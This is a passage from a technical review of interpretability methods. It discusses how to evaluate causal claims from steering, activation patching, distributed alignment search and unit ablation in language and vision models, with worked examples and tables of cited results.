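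This head reads well, so Robbani tested whether it also affects the model's predictions of survey answers. The test copied the head's output from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. If W is the distance between the predicted answers and the first group's real answers, then:

shift = W before the patch − W after the patch

A positive shift means that the patch moved the prediction in the right direction. Robbani compared the head with all 32 heads of the layer for three pairs of attributes, using 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions for each:

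| Attributes | Head 16 alone | All 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | −0.0001 | +0.0067 (p = 0.019) |
| Religion and party | −0.0004 | +0.0034 (p = 0.15) |
| Race and religion | −0.0005 | +0.0017 (p = 0.29) |

For race and religion, patching head 16 did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs of groups. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, all 12 would come out worse by chance once in 2¹² = 4,096 times. Robbani also shuffled the numbers in the copied output. The shuffled output changed the predictions about twice as much as the unshuffled output, but in no consistent direction, so disturbance alone doesn't explain why the head pushed the wrong way.

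The contrast between the single head and the whole layer is less clear. In the one case where patching the single head had a reliable effect in the wrong direction, patching all 32 heads had no clear effect. The result for age and party compares the two more directly, but it is not significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest result for all 32 heads was for race and political ideology (p = 0.002), but Robbani reports no single-head test for that pair.

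The effects are also tiny. Even replacing the whole description of the person in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2% of their average error. The model may also store the same information in several layers, so patching one layer could understate its role. Patching layers 11 and 18 together hardly changed the result for age and party, but Robbani did not try this with the other attributes for which redundancy seems likely.

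### Is it the word or its sound?

A unit of the right size can still be mislabeled. When Deng and colleagues steered the model towards the verb "sink" in questions about the past tense, it sometimes answered "sought" or "slid". They suggest that their "sink" group may instead represent words that begin with "s". A researcher who checked only whether the model stopped using the original verb would count these answers as successes.

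*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a similar mismatch with rhymes. Jacopin used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but have features that reconstruct what the MLPs in several layers add to the residual stream. In one prompt for Gemma 2 2B, the third line of a poem ended in "about". When Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and strengthened a feature for "around" at the last token of the prompt, the probability of "around" as the next word rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. The same change had almost no effect at any earlier token.

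According to Jacopin, a transcoder with about 426,000 features distinguishes "-air" from "-out" but not "chair" from "stair". The name "chair" would be too narrow for an "-air" feature, because the feature affects every word with that rhyme. A larger transcoder for the same language model, with about 2.5 million features, has separate features for 209 words. Whether a feature stands for a word or a rhyme therefore depends partly on the size of the transcoder.

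The evidence for rhyme features is weaker than this description suggests. Jacopin named each feature after the word closest to its direction, then sorted the words into rhyme groups with a pronouncing dictionary, so the groups are not based on the features' effects. For the steering tests, Jacopin reports only the probability of one chosen word. If the "around" feature selects a rhyme, it should also raise the probabilities of "ground" and "found" more than those of unrelated words. Strong effects were also rare. With the smaller transcoder, the chosen word reached a probability of at least 0.1 in only 9 of 136 tests.

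### Days of the week on a circle

For some concepts, no single direction is enough, however well it is named. Place the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, starting with Monday at (1, 0):

day k = (cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A probe that reads only the first coordinate gives the same output for both. But ablating that coordinate may have little effect, because the second coordinate is different for each of the seven days.

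Steering has a similar problem. Moving from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78), but moving from Thursday to Friday means adding (0, −0.87), so no single vector moves every day forward by one. Rotating the activation by about 51° does, but this requires both dimensions.

Shi and colleagues report that Engels and others found such circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. Patching only the circle reproduced most of the effect of patching the whole layer, both in that model and in Llama 3 8B. A two-dimensional unit seems proportional here, since it leaves out thousands of dimensions and loses little of the effect.

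A circle in the activations isn't enough to establish this. GPT-2 small also has clear circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and nobody tested whether its circles affect the answers. Another group showed that compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features can produce a circle.

SAEs are poorly suited to finding such units because each SAE feature has only one direction. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on Llama 3.1 8B in which SAEs covered curved representations with many overlapping features, each active on a small part of the curve. To represent years, most of the SAEs used some features for decades and others for the last digit. A label such as "the 1990s" may describe one of these features correctly without showing that it belongs to a larger structure. Similarity in direction did not reliably identify which features belong together, but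 measures of joint activity did for days, colors and temperatures. This supports Deng and colleagues' decision to group features by when they are active.

### Why not claim the whole layer?

Even if groups often have larger effects than single features, adding more features to a group makes the claim less specific. At the extreme, the claim covers a whole layer, as in "layer 11 represents demographic identity". That may be true, but a reader can't tell from it which part of the layer to change or how.

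Changing more of the activation doesn't always help, either. Jacopin replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from a prompt that should lead to a different rhyme. This greatly lowered the score of the model's original choice but never made the target word the most likely one. Becoming the most likely word is a stricter test than the rise in probability that Jacopin used for single features. Robbani found that amplifying the 32-head patch fivefold moved predictions away from the real answers for all three pairs of attributes.

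One way to limit a claim is to compare the chosen part of a vector with the remainder. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and others, who built a direction for each token from how strongly changes in the activation affect the chance of producing that token. They split each concept's vector into a part made from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part typically held 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When the model had to name a member of a category, swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The experiment used a proprietary model, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication.

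Another safeguard is to require that the set be minimal, so that dropping any feature would weaken the effect. If five features raise cheerfulness by 3 points, a researcher can drop one and measure again. If the effect is still 3 points, the researcher leaves that feature out and tries the next. When features are redundant, the final set depends on the order in which they are tested, so there may be several minimal sets. The features that need to be in the set also depend on its purpose. In the first row of the table of two features, turning up either feature produces cheerful text, but a developer who wants to prevent cheerful text has to remove both.

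Even a minimal set needs a control of matched size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the effects of ablating equally large sets of features chosen by a probe, by the sensitivity of the output, or at random. But because most SAE features are inactive on any given token, a random set of the same size may be too weak a control. Hoang and colleagues avoided this by choosing control features that were active about as often and as strongly as the ones they tested. By this standard, their selected sets varied widely in importance. Removing a set lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in one combination of task and SAE type, but by only 4 in another.

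For steering, the controls should also match the total size of the change, as they did in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's test of three features suppressed together. Robbani's test of race and ideology had a suitable control because it compared all 32 heads of layer 11 with all 32 in a randomly chosen layer.

Finally, the description of a set of features should predict the effects of interventions that nobody used to choose the set. Deng and colleagues selected their country groups mainly by ablating them, then replaced a country and a type of fact at the same time. If the descriptions are right, replacing the groups for China and currency with those for Nigeria and language should make the model answer "English" to a question about China's currency. The model gave that answer a probability of 96%.

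The circle of days allows an even stricter test. A researcher could fit the circle to five days, calculate where the other two should be, and put those activations into the model. Copying a whole layer from a prompt about Tuesday can make the model answer as if it were Tuesday, but it doesn't predict which activation would represent a day the researcher hasn't recorded.

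## What does activation patching prove, and how can it mislead?

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value the network computed on another input. Its results usually look like stronger causal evidence than steering results, because a steering vector can push an activation to a value that no text would produce. A successful patch shows that, for one pair of inputs, changing this value changes the output. Claims about what the value represents, or where the network performs the computation, need more evidence.

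### One experiment from start to finish

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, uses two prompts about landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Call the Eiffel Tower prompt clean and the Colosseum prompt corrupted. The researcher copies the activation at one layer and token from the clean run into the corrupted one, and measures the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Then:

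normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.7

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Researchers repeat the patch at every layer and token to see where the effect is large. The effects at different places don't have to add up to 1, because information about the landmark passes through many layers in turn, and patching any one of them might restore most of the clean result.

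The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest patching between "The Colosseum is in" and an Italian version of it to find the components that track the language. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country instead finds the components that determine which fact the model recalls. Patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, no matter how much the answer depends on them.

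The result also depends on the measure. Suppose a patch damages the model so that it no longer favors either city. The score difference rises from −1 to 0, which gives a normalized effect of 0.2, although the patch transferred no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the score difference to other measures, but advise also checking the two scores separately. Probabilities can be more misleading, because adding 2 to a token's score may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

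### Restoring an answer and corrupting it

The patch above restores an answer, and researchers call this denoising. In noising, they copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and see whether the answer breaks. If noising lowered the score difference from 4 to 3, it would remove only 0.2 of the gap between the two runs, even at a place where denoising had an effect of 0.7. Both numbers can be right, because denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient when the rest of the input is corrupted, and noising tests whether it is necessary when the rest is clean.

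Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score for "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion, so a researcher who uses corrupting patches finds every part of the circuit. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring the completion back, because the word "Peace" is still missing, and the neuron is the only part that can restore it alone.

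Patching the neuron succeeds because its stored value already reflects the earlier computation. A restoring patch at a late layer therefore shows that the necessary information has arrived there, but gives little evidence about which component computed it. The head in this circuit also carries relevant information, the word "Nobel", but patching it alone doesn't change the output because that word is useless without the other one. *PatchLens* states that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else, which is wrong in this case.

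### When other components take over

Corrupting patches have the opposite weakness and can miss redundant components. In language models, some attention heads do little on a task until another head fails, then partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the score difference would lower it by only 0.6, so the head would still be visible but look less than a third as important as it is.

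Some heads also push against the right answer. Suppose the helpful heads add 6 to the score difference and the harmful ones subtract 2, so the model's normal difference is 4. A researcher who finds helpful heads that add 4, and none of the harmful ones, will measure a full recovery even though a third of the helpful contribution is missing.

Patching components one at a time can therefore be a poor guide to what they do together. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested ways of finding circuits. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and then has John give something to the other person. The model should complete it with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, patching each connection separately gave the best circuits of any method. In a small Qwen model, the same method's circuits scored 0.49 for distance from the full model's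 behavior, where 0 is best and random circuits scored 0.72. A fast approximation of patching scored 0.01. Exact patching was so slow that it was run on fewer examples, which may partly explain its poor result.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A normalized effect shows that an activation matters for a behavior. To test a claim about what the activation represents, researchers can specify an algorithm the network might be following and check whether the algorithm and the network respond in the same way to the same changes.

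Mueller and colleagues use the example of adding two-digit numbers. In the algorithm people learn at school, one variable records whether to carry a one. It is 1 for 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 is more than 9, and 0 for 30 + 47. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but set the carry variable to its value for 30 + 47, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42.

The researcher then makes the matching change in the network. This requires an alignment, which is a hypothesis about which part of which activation corresponds to the carry variable. The network runs on "17 + 25 =", and the researcher overwrites that part with its value from the run on "30 + 47 =". If the network also outputs 32, this is a piece of evidence for the alignment. Such a swap is called an interchange intervention, and the score is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

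interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the same output / all swaps

If the algorithm and the network agree on every permitted swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for those swaps. This test is much stricter than checking whether a patch changes something, because the network must match the algorithm's exact output for each pair of inputs, including pairs for which nothing should change.

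A good set of input pairs also separates rival hypotheses. Suppose one prompt is a multiple-choice question with options A to D, where D is correct, and the other is a version with options W to Z, where the second option, X, is correct. If an activation copied from the second prompt into the first encodes the answer's position, the model should now choose B. If it encodes the answer's letter, the model should choose X.

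### Learning where to patch

There are far too many directions in an activation to test each one by hand. *Distributed alignment search*, usually called DAS, learns the alignment instead. It rotates the activation into new coordinates, reserves some of them for the algorithm's variable, swaps those between two runs and rotates the result back. With a single direction v of length one, this amounts to:

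h′ = h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) v

The base is the input the network runs on, and the source is the input that provides the new value. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the rotation, so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four alternatives: swapping single entries of the activation, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), SAE features or the whole activation. They used the algorithm to choose which entries, components and SAE features to swap, but only DAS could build new directions to fit the algorithm. For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies in the best layer were:

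| Variable | DAS | Single entries | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Position of the answer | 91% | 73% | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Language of a city | 70% | 64% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Country of a city | 64% | 59% | 54% | 57% | 53% |
| Carry the one | 65% | 58% | 56% | 55% | 45% |

DAS did best overall, as expected, since it can build a direction for the purpose. SAE features did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation vector. Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama and none in Gemma 2 2B. These models may add numbers differently, or represent the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

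The accuracies for cities make the patches look more effective than they are. Half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change and half about one that should stay the same, so a patch that did nothing would score about 50%.

### A direction that wakes a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction trained until patching it works can change the output as intended even though the network normally doesn't use it.

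In a simple example, an activation has two entries. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the concept, but it is disconnected because no later layer uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is dormant, staying at 0 on every input. Neither entry plays any part in how the network handles the concept.

Now let the base activation be (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0), and patch along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's score along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the difference is √2:

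h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second entry from 0 to 1, which changes the output. The difference along the diagonal comes entirely from the disconnected entry, but the patch writes half of it into the dormant one. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal represents the concept.

Two checks reveal the problem. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output, so patching part of the activation appears to have more effect than patching all of it. Patching along (0, 1) alone, without the disconnected part of the diagonal, doesn't change the output either, because the second coordinate is 0 for both inputs.

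Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. The model answers using a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the hidden activation of an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The MLP compresses this activation from 3,072 entries to 768, so at least three quarters of the activation's dimensions can't affect anything later. They also trained a direction in the residual stream, which all later layers read.

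| What they patched | Reduction in the score difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
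| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of more than 100% means the model on average favored the wrong name after the patch. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, but the MLP direction fails them. Makelov and colleagues therefore still recommend searching for learned directions, but in the residual stream, and backing up the result with evidence about which components write to the direction and which read from it.

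### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They repeated the experiment and got almost the same accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret the results.

They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 solves more than 90% of the original task. They also point out that the score difference can fall sharply without changing the model's behavior. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the difference halves but the model still chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a reduction of nearly half is large for one component, because a few such components together would change the answer.

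Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object that the check for disconnected parts can reject a good direction. Their argument uses a small network from the original paper. For an input x, the network computes three hidden values and then the output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output equals the input. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of the third entry faithful because it carries x to the output, and they call the diagonal direction between the first two entries illusory. Patching either direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the faithful direction and repeated the patch, the output was only 1.8.

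However, they didn't scale what was left of the direction back to length one, as the formula for patching along a direction requires. The right-hand columns of this table show what happens with and without that step:

| Direction | Output after patching all of it | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third entry ("faithful") | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal of the first two ("illusory") | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

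Rescaling removes the loss entirely in this network, although Wu, Geiger and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. Their objection to the check still holds in another form, because both directions pass with rescaling, and the "illusory" one keeps more of its effect without it. The check fails here because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same direction. The check can distinguish between directions in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

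Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction between faithful and illusory directions is artificial in the small network, since rotating its coordinates swaps the two. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and there is good evidence that different components have different functions. Someone who doesn't accept components as natural boundaries can still describe the MLP as containing two signals that normally cancel out.

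The strongest evidence against that description comes from another experiment by Makelov and colleagues. They replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that changed the answers, with an even stronger effect. If such directions exist regardless of what the layer has learned, finding one tells us little about that learning. The direction can still be useful to someone who only wants to change the answer.

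### Activations that no input produces

An interchange intervention stays within the set of activations that inputs can produce when it patches a whole activation, but not when it patches only part of one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, however, say that interchange interventions stay within this set by their nature. In the small network, every input gives a vector of the form (x, 0, x), but patching along the diagonal from 5 into 1 gives (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. In the example with two entries, the second entry was 0 for all inputs, and the patch changed it to 1. Such a patch is fat-handed by the standards for a clean intervention, since it changes a variable that the source input would have left alone.

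Makelov and colleagues saw this happen in GPT-2. Before the patch, the MLP's output hardly differed between the two name orders along the direction that the name-copying heads read. After the patch, it differed strongly, with the opposite sign.

Patching a whole component is safer, and Heimersheim and Nanda think it usually keeps a model closer to its normal activations than ablation does. But the mix of patched and unpatched activations can still be unusual. If a researcher copies the Eiffel Tower activation into a middle layer, later attention heads can still read "Colosseum" from other tokens and earlier layers, and no ordinary text would produce that combination.

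An early method for tracing facts, which corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the input vectors, had a related problem. With slightly less noise than the original study used, the model recovered the right answer, so the apparent location of a fact could depend on how unusual the corrupted run was.

Researchers can compare patched activations with the range the network normally produces. If patching along a direction changes behavior only when it pushes the activation outside that range, the experiment shows how the network can respond to such values, but not how it uses the ones it normally computes. An out-of-range value is a reason to doubt the result but doesn't refute it, since a later layer may process the value in the usual way.

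### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

DAS can only rotate an activation, so it assumes that variables correspond to directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the alignment to be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

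Two of the assumptions show why. The first is that the network never gives two inputs the same activation, so a complicated enough function can work out the input from the activation and look up the value of any variable in the algorithm. The second is that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, so the function can translate a swapped value into an activation that produces the required answer. The algorithm's structure then comes from the alignment, not the network. The remaining assumptions are fairly mild, for example that the set of possible inputs is countable.

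The theorem proves only that such a function exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found some by training. They tested Pythia models on the two-name task, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. Nonlinear alignments reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With linear alignments, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, and came close to 100% only at the end.

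So a high score means much more if the alignment is simple. But a simple alignment will miss any variable that the network represents in a complicated way, which may be what happened with the carry variable in MIB. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers who study probes had the same argument years earlier and never settled it.

One safeguard is to test on new kinds of inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear alignment on one set of names, and it failed on another. It did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out sample would not have revealed the failure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues put unseen names in the private part of MIB's test data for this task, and Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns. A second safeguard is to repeat the whole procedure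 on a network with random weights. If the score is just as high there, it is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

People often patch a model because they want to change it, and it seems natural to edit a fact at the place where patching has the largest effect. A well-known editing method called ROME took this approach. Its developers used a form of patching to trace facts to certain MLP layers, then made a small change to the weights of one layer:

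W′ = W + abᵀ

The added term makes the layer output more of the vector a whenever its activation points along b. This can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

Hase and others (2023) found that the location identified by tracing did not predict where such edits work. Makelov and colleagues say that editing succeeded even in layers where the model supposedly did not store the fact, and they think dormant pathways explain this. In GPT-2 XL, they replaced ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction, and the two were very similar across layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, its effect on the new answer almost vanished.

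An edit is supposed to change the model, so it can legitimately use a dormant pathway, but its success is not evidence that the layer stored the fact. Patching can't replace a direct test of the edit, because an activation can be important for recalling a fact without being a good place to change it.

Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find directions that swap one landmark's city for another's. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may simply return the source's answer and would probably not work for any other landmark.

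### Assumptions that papers don't state

Each of these failures violates an assumption behind patching experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) lists three of these assumptions. The first is that the components under study account for all the causal pathways, which is false if a backup head takes over. The second is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. The third is that the measure reflects the behavior the researcher cares about, which a score difference doesn't do if it rises only because the patch damaged the model.

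Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers for such assumptions. None had a section on them, although six discussed them in part. Seven contained no test that could have shown an assumption to be false, and three had a partial test. Five papers used a good score on some measure to support a causal claim without explaining what would make the score good evidence, and three others did this to some extent.

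The ten papers are not a random sample, and only one person classified them. In a second audit, two people reviewed 30 papers and found no section on assumptions in any of them. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would rarely be visible. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. The audits can't show how common the problem is, and a paper could state its assumptions clearly without giving them a section.

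Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. For a patched attention head, authors could write, "We assume that no other head takes over when we corrupt this one. If one does, we have underestimated the effect." They could then test the assumption by corrupting the likely backup heads at the same time.

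### Invariance, specificity and proportionality

A single patch provides little evidence about invariance because it tests only one pair of prompts. Researchers can extend this evidence, as Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) do in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They gave models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and a second description with the same structure but the names Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth", in all layers, with those at "Eve".

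If the models store a relationship as a property of the person, the copied activations should contain "has mother Daisy", and the models should answer that Eve's mother is Daisy. If they store the family structure separately and attach names to it, Eve should take Beth's place as Alice's daughter. The models answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol were Eve's daughter, even though the second half of the description still named Beth as Carol's mother.

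Qin and colleagues used new names in every trial and tested 11 models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They covered 14 kinds of relationship, including age comparisons and biological interactions. The pattern held in every setting and for every model that could do the task. This is much stronger evidence of invariance than a high score on one set of prompts, because the experiment could easily have shown that the pattern didn't hold.

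Specificity is harder to achieve, because matched prompts reduce the number of differences that a patch copies but can't separate properties that change together. MIB tests this directly with questions about cities from RAVEL, and even the best alignments often failed them. Patching also gives little evidence about fine-grained influence, because researchers can copy only values that some input produces. With a two-valued variable, they learn what happens when it flips, but not whether a smaller change would have a smaller effect.

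On proportionality, patching tends to favor units that are too large. Copying the whole activation at the best layer transferred the answer letter in 100% of MIB's tests, as expected if that activation already contains the finished answer. Copying did much worse at transferring the answer's position, which requires changing one variable while leaving another alone. Qin and colleagues replaced the activations of all layers at a token, so their result helps show how models organize relationships but not which layer or direction is responsible. Patching a single head may have no effect because the unit is too small.

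For the hotel reviews, a researcher could patch a supposed sentiment direction from "The film was superb, and the acting was" into "The hotel was filthy, and the staff were". If the direction carries sentiment, the model should now describe the staff with a positive word that suits them, such as "friendly". If it continues with "brilliant" or "convincing", the patch has probably copied the next word from the film review. A test that counted only positive words would miss this difference.

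## Do the same standards work for vision models?

Researchers disagreed about whether readable units matter in image classifiers several years before they began training SAEs on language models. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested units that respond mostly to one class of image. In the convolutional networks they studied, a unit is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. They scored each unit by its average activity on different classes:

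selectivity = (average on its top class − average on the others) / (average on its top class + average on the others)

A unit with an average activity of 8 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, selective units mattered no more than others.

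Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They added that they had tested selectivity only for whole classes, so the result might not apply to units that respond to smaller features, such as wheels.

### One ablation, two verdicts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also removed single units but looked at each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that is active on beds lowered its overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy hides such losses because it is an average:

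overall drop = (drop in class 1 + … + drop in class 365) / 365

A drop of 23 points in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

The same ablations can support opposite conclusions about a unit's importance. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but the more it reduced accuracy on the class it affected most. Both results are correct, because whether a bed unit "matters" depends on whether we measure accuracy on bedrooms or across all 365 classes.

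Any disturbance could look targeted if the worst-hit class is picked out afterwards. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random directions in the same layer and found that the worst-hit class usually suffered less than when they removed a unit. They also used units from three networks to learn to predict which class a unit's removal would damage most. On two other networks, these predictions were right about 38% of the time, with 365 classes to choose from.

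Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from another classifier of places. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by how much each contributed to recognizing ski resorts in the training images, then tested the groups on new images:

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other places (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.3%) |
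|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top 20 units are almost irrelevant by the measure in the last column but account for nearly all of the performance in the middle column. The four most important respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing just those four lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%.

Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes impairs them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity is important early in training. Neither finding contradicts the claim that a particular trained network uses its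 bed unit to recognize bedrooms.

### Switching on a door

Bau and colleagues also studied a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into images. Unlike units in a classifier, which respond to a tree already in the image, units in a GAN are active before the image exists.

They labeled units by comparing where each one was most active with where another network, a segmentation model, found objects in the picture:

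overlap = area where both agree / area that either one marks

They then took a GAN that draws churches and removed the 20 units that overlapped most with trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and the GAN drew the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The remaining trees suggest that other units also help to draw them.

In this case, units chosen for reading well also controlled the output. This is less surprising than it would be in a classifier, because the units were labeled by comparing them with what the network then produces. That comparison resembles the output scores that helped Arad and colleagues find SAE features that steer.

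*On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) also increased the activation of 20 door units at one location at a time. This often added a door when the location was on a building, especially where there was already a window, and the door's size and style suited the building. It almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. The paper traced the change through the network and found that it affected later layers less near trees and sky, but does not explain how those layers suppress it.

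These units are therefore better described as drawing a door where the surroundings allow one, because "these units draw doors" does not hold at every location. A researcher can test the better description by predicting where doors will appear in new pictures.

### What in the image causes the feature?

With images, it is easy to separate two causal questions about a feature. One is what in the image makes the feature active, and the other is what the feature does to the output. If z is the feature's activity and y is the output, the two effects are:

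effect on the feature = z(edited image) − z(original image)

effect of the feature = y(with the feature changed) − y(without the change)

The photographs that activate a feature most don't show what the feature responds to or whether it affects the model's output. If birds usually sit on branches, the feature could be responding to the birds or the branches. Covering the bird and measuring the feature again would show which, but not whether the feature affects the output, because later layers may not use it.

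Researchers have also tried to show what activates a unit by using feature visualizations, artificial images that an algorithm adjusts until the unit is as active as possible. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether these images help people predict how editing a photograph changes a unit's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a different part of each with a square patch. People looked at nine reference images for the unit and then chose the copy they thought would activate it more.

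Participants who saw feature visualizations were right 68% of the time according to the abstract, or 67% according to the results section. Those who saw photographs or other reference images were right 66% to 67% of the time, and those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would give 63% without any knowledge of the unit. The visualizations therefore helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did.

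The first question is harder for vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and treat each one as a token, and attention then moves information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show that the patch where an SAE feature is most active may not contain what activates it. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. Their method, CaFE, works backwards through the network to estimate how much each patch contributed, and it attributed the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

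These estimates are calculations, so Han and colleagues checked them with an insertion test, which does change the image. They start with a blank image and add patches of the original one by one, in order of estimated importance, measuring the feature's activity after each step. A better order restores the activity sooner. Suppose a feature reaches an activity of 10 if both the pills and the face are visible, and otherwise stays at 0:

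| Order | After 1 patch | After 2 | After 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills, face, floor | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
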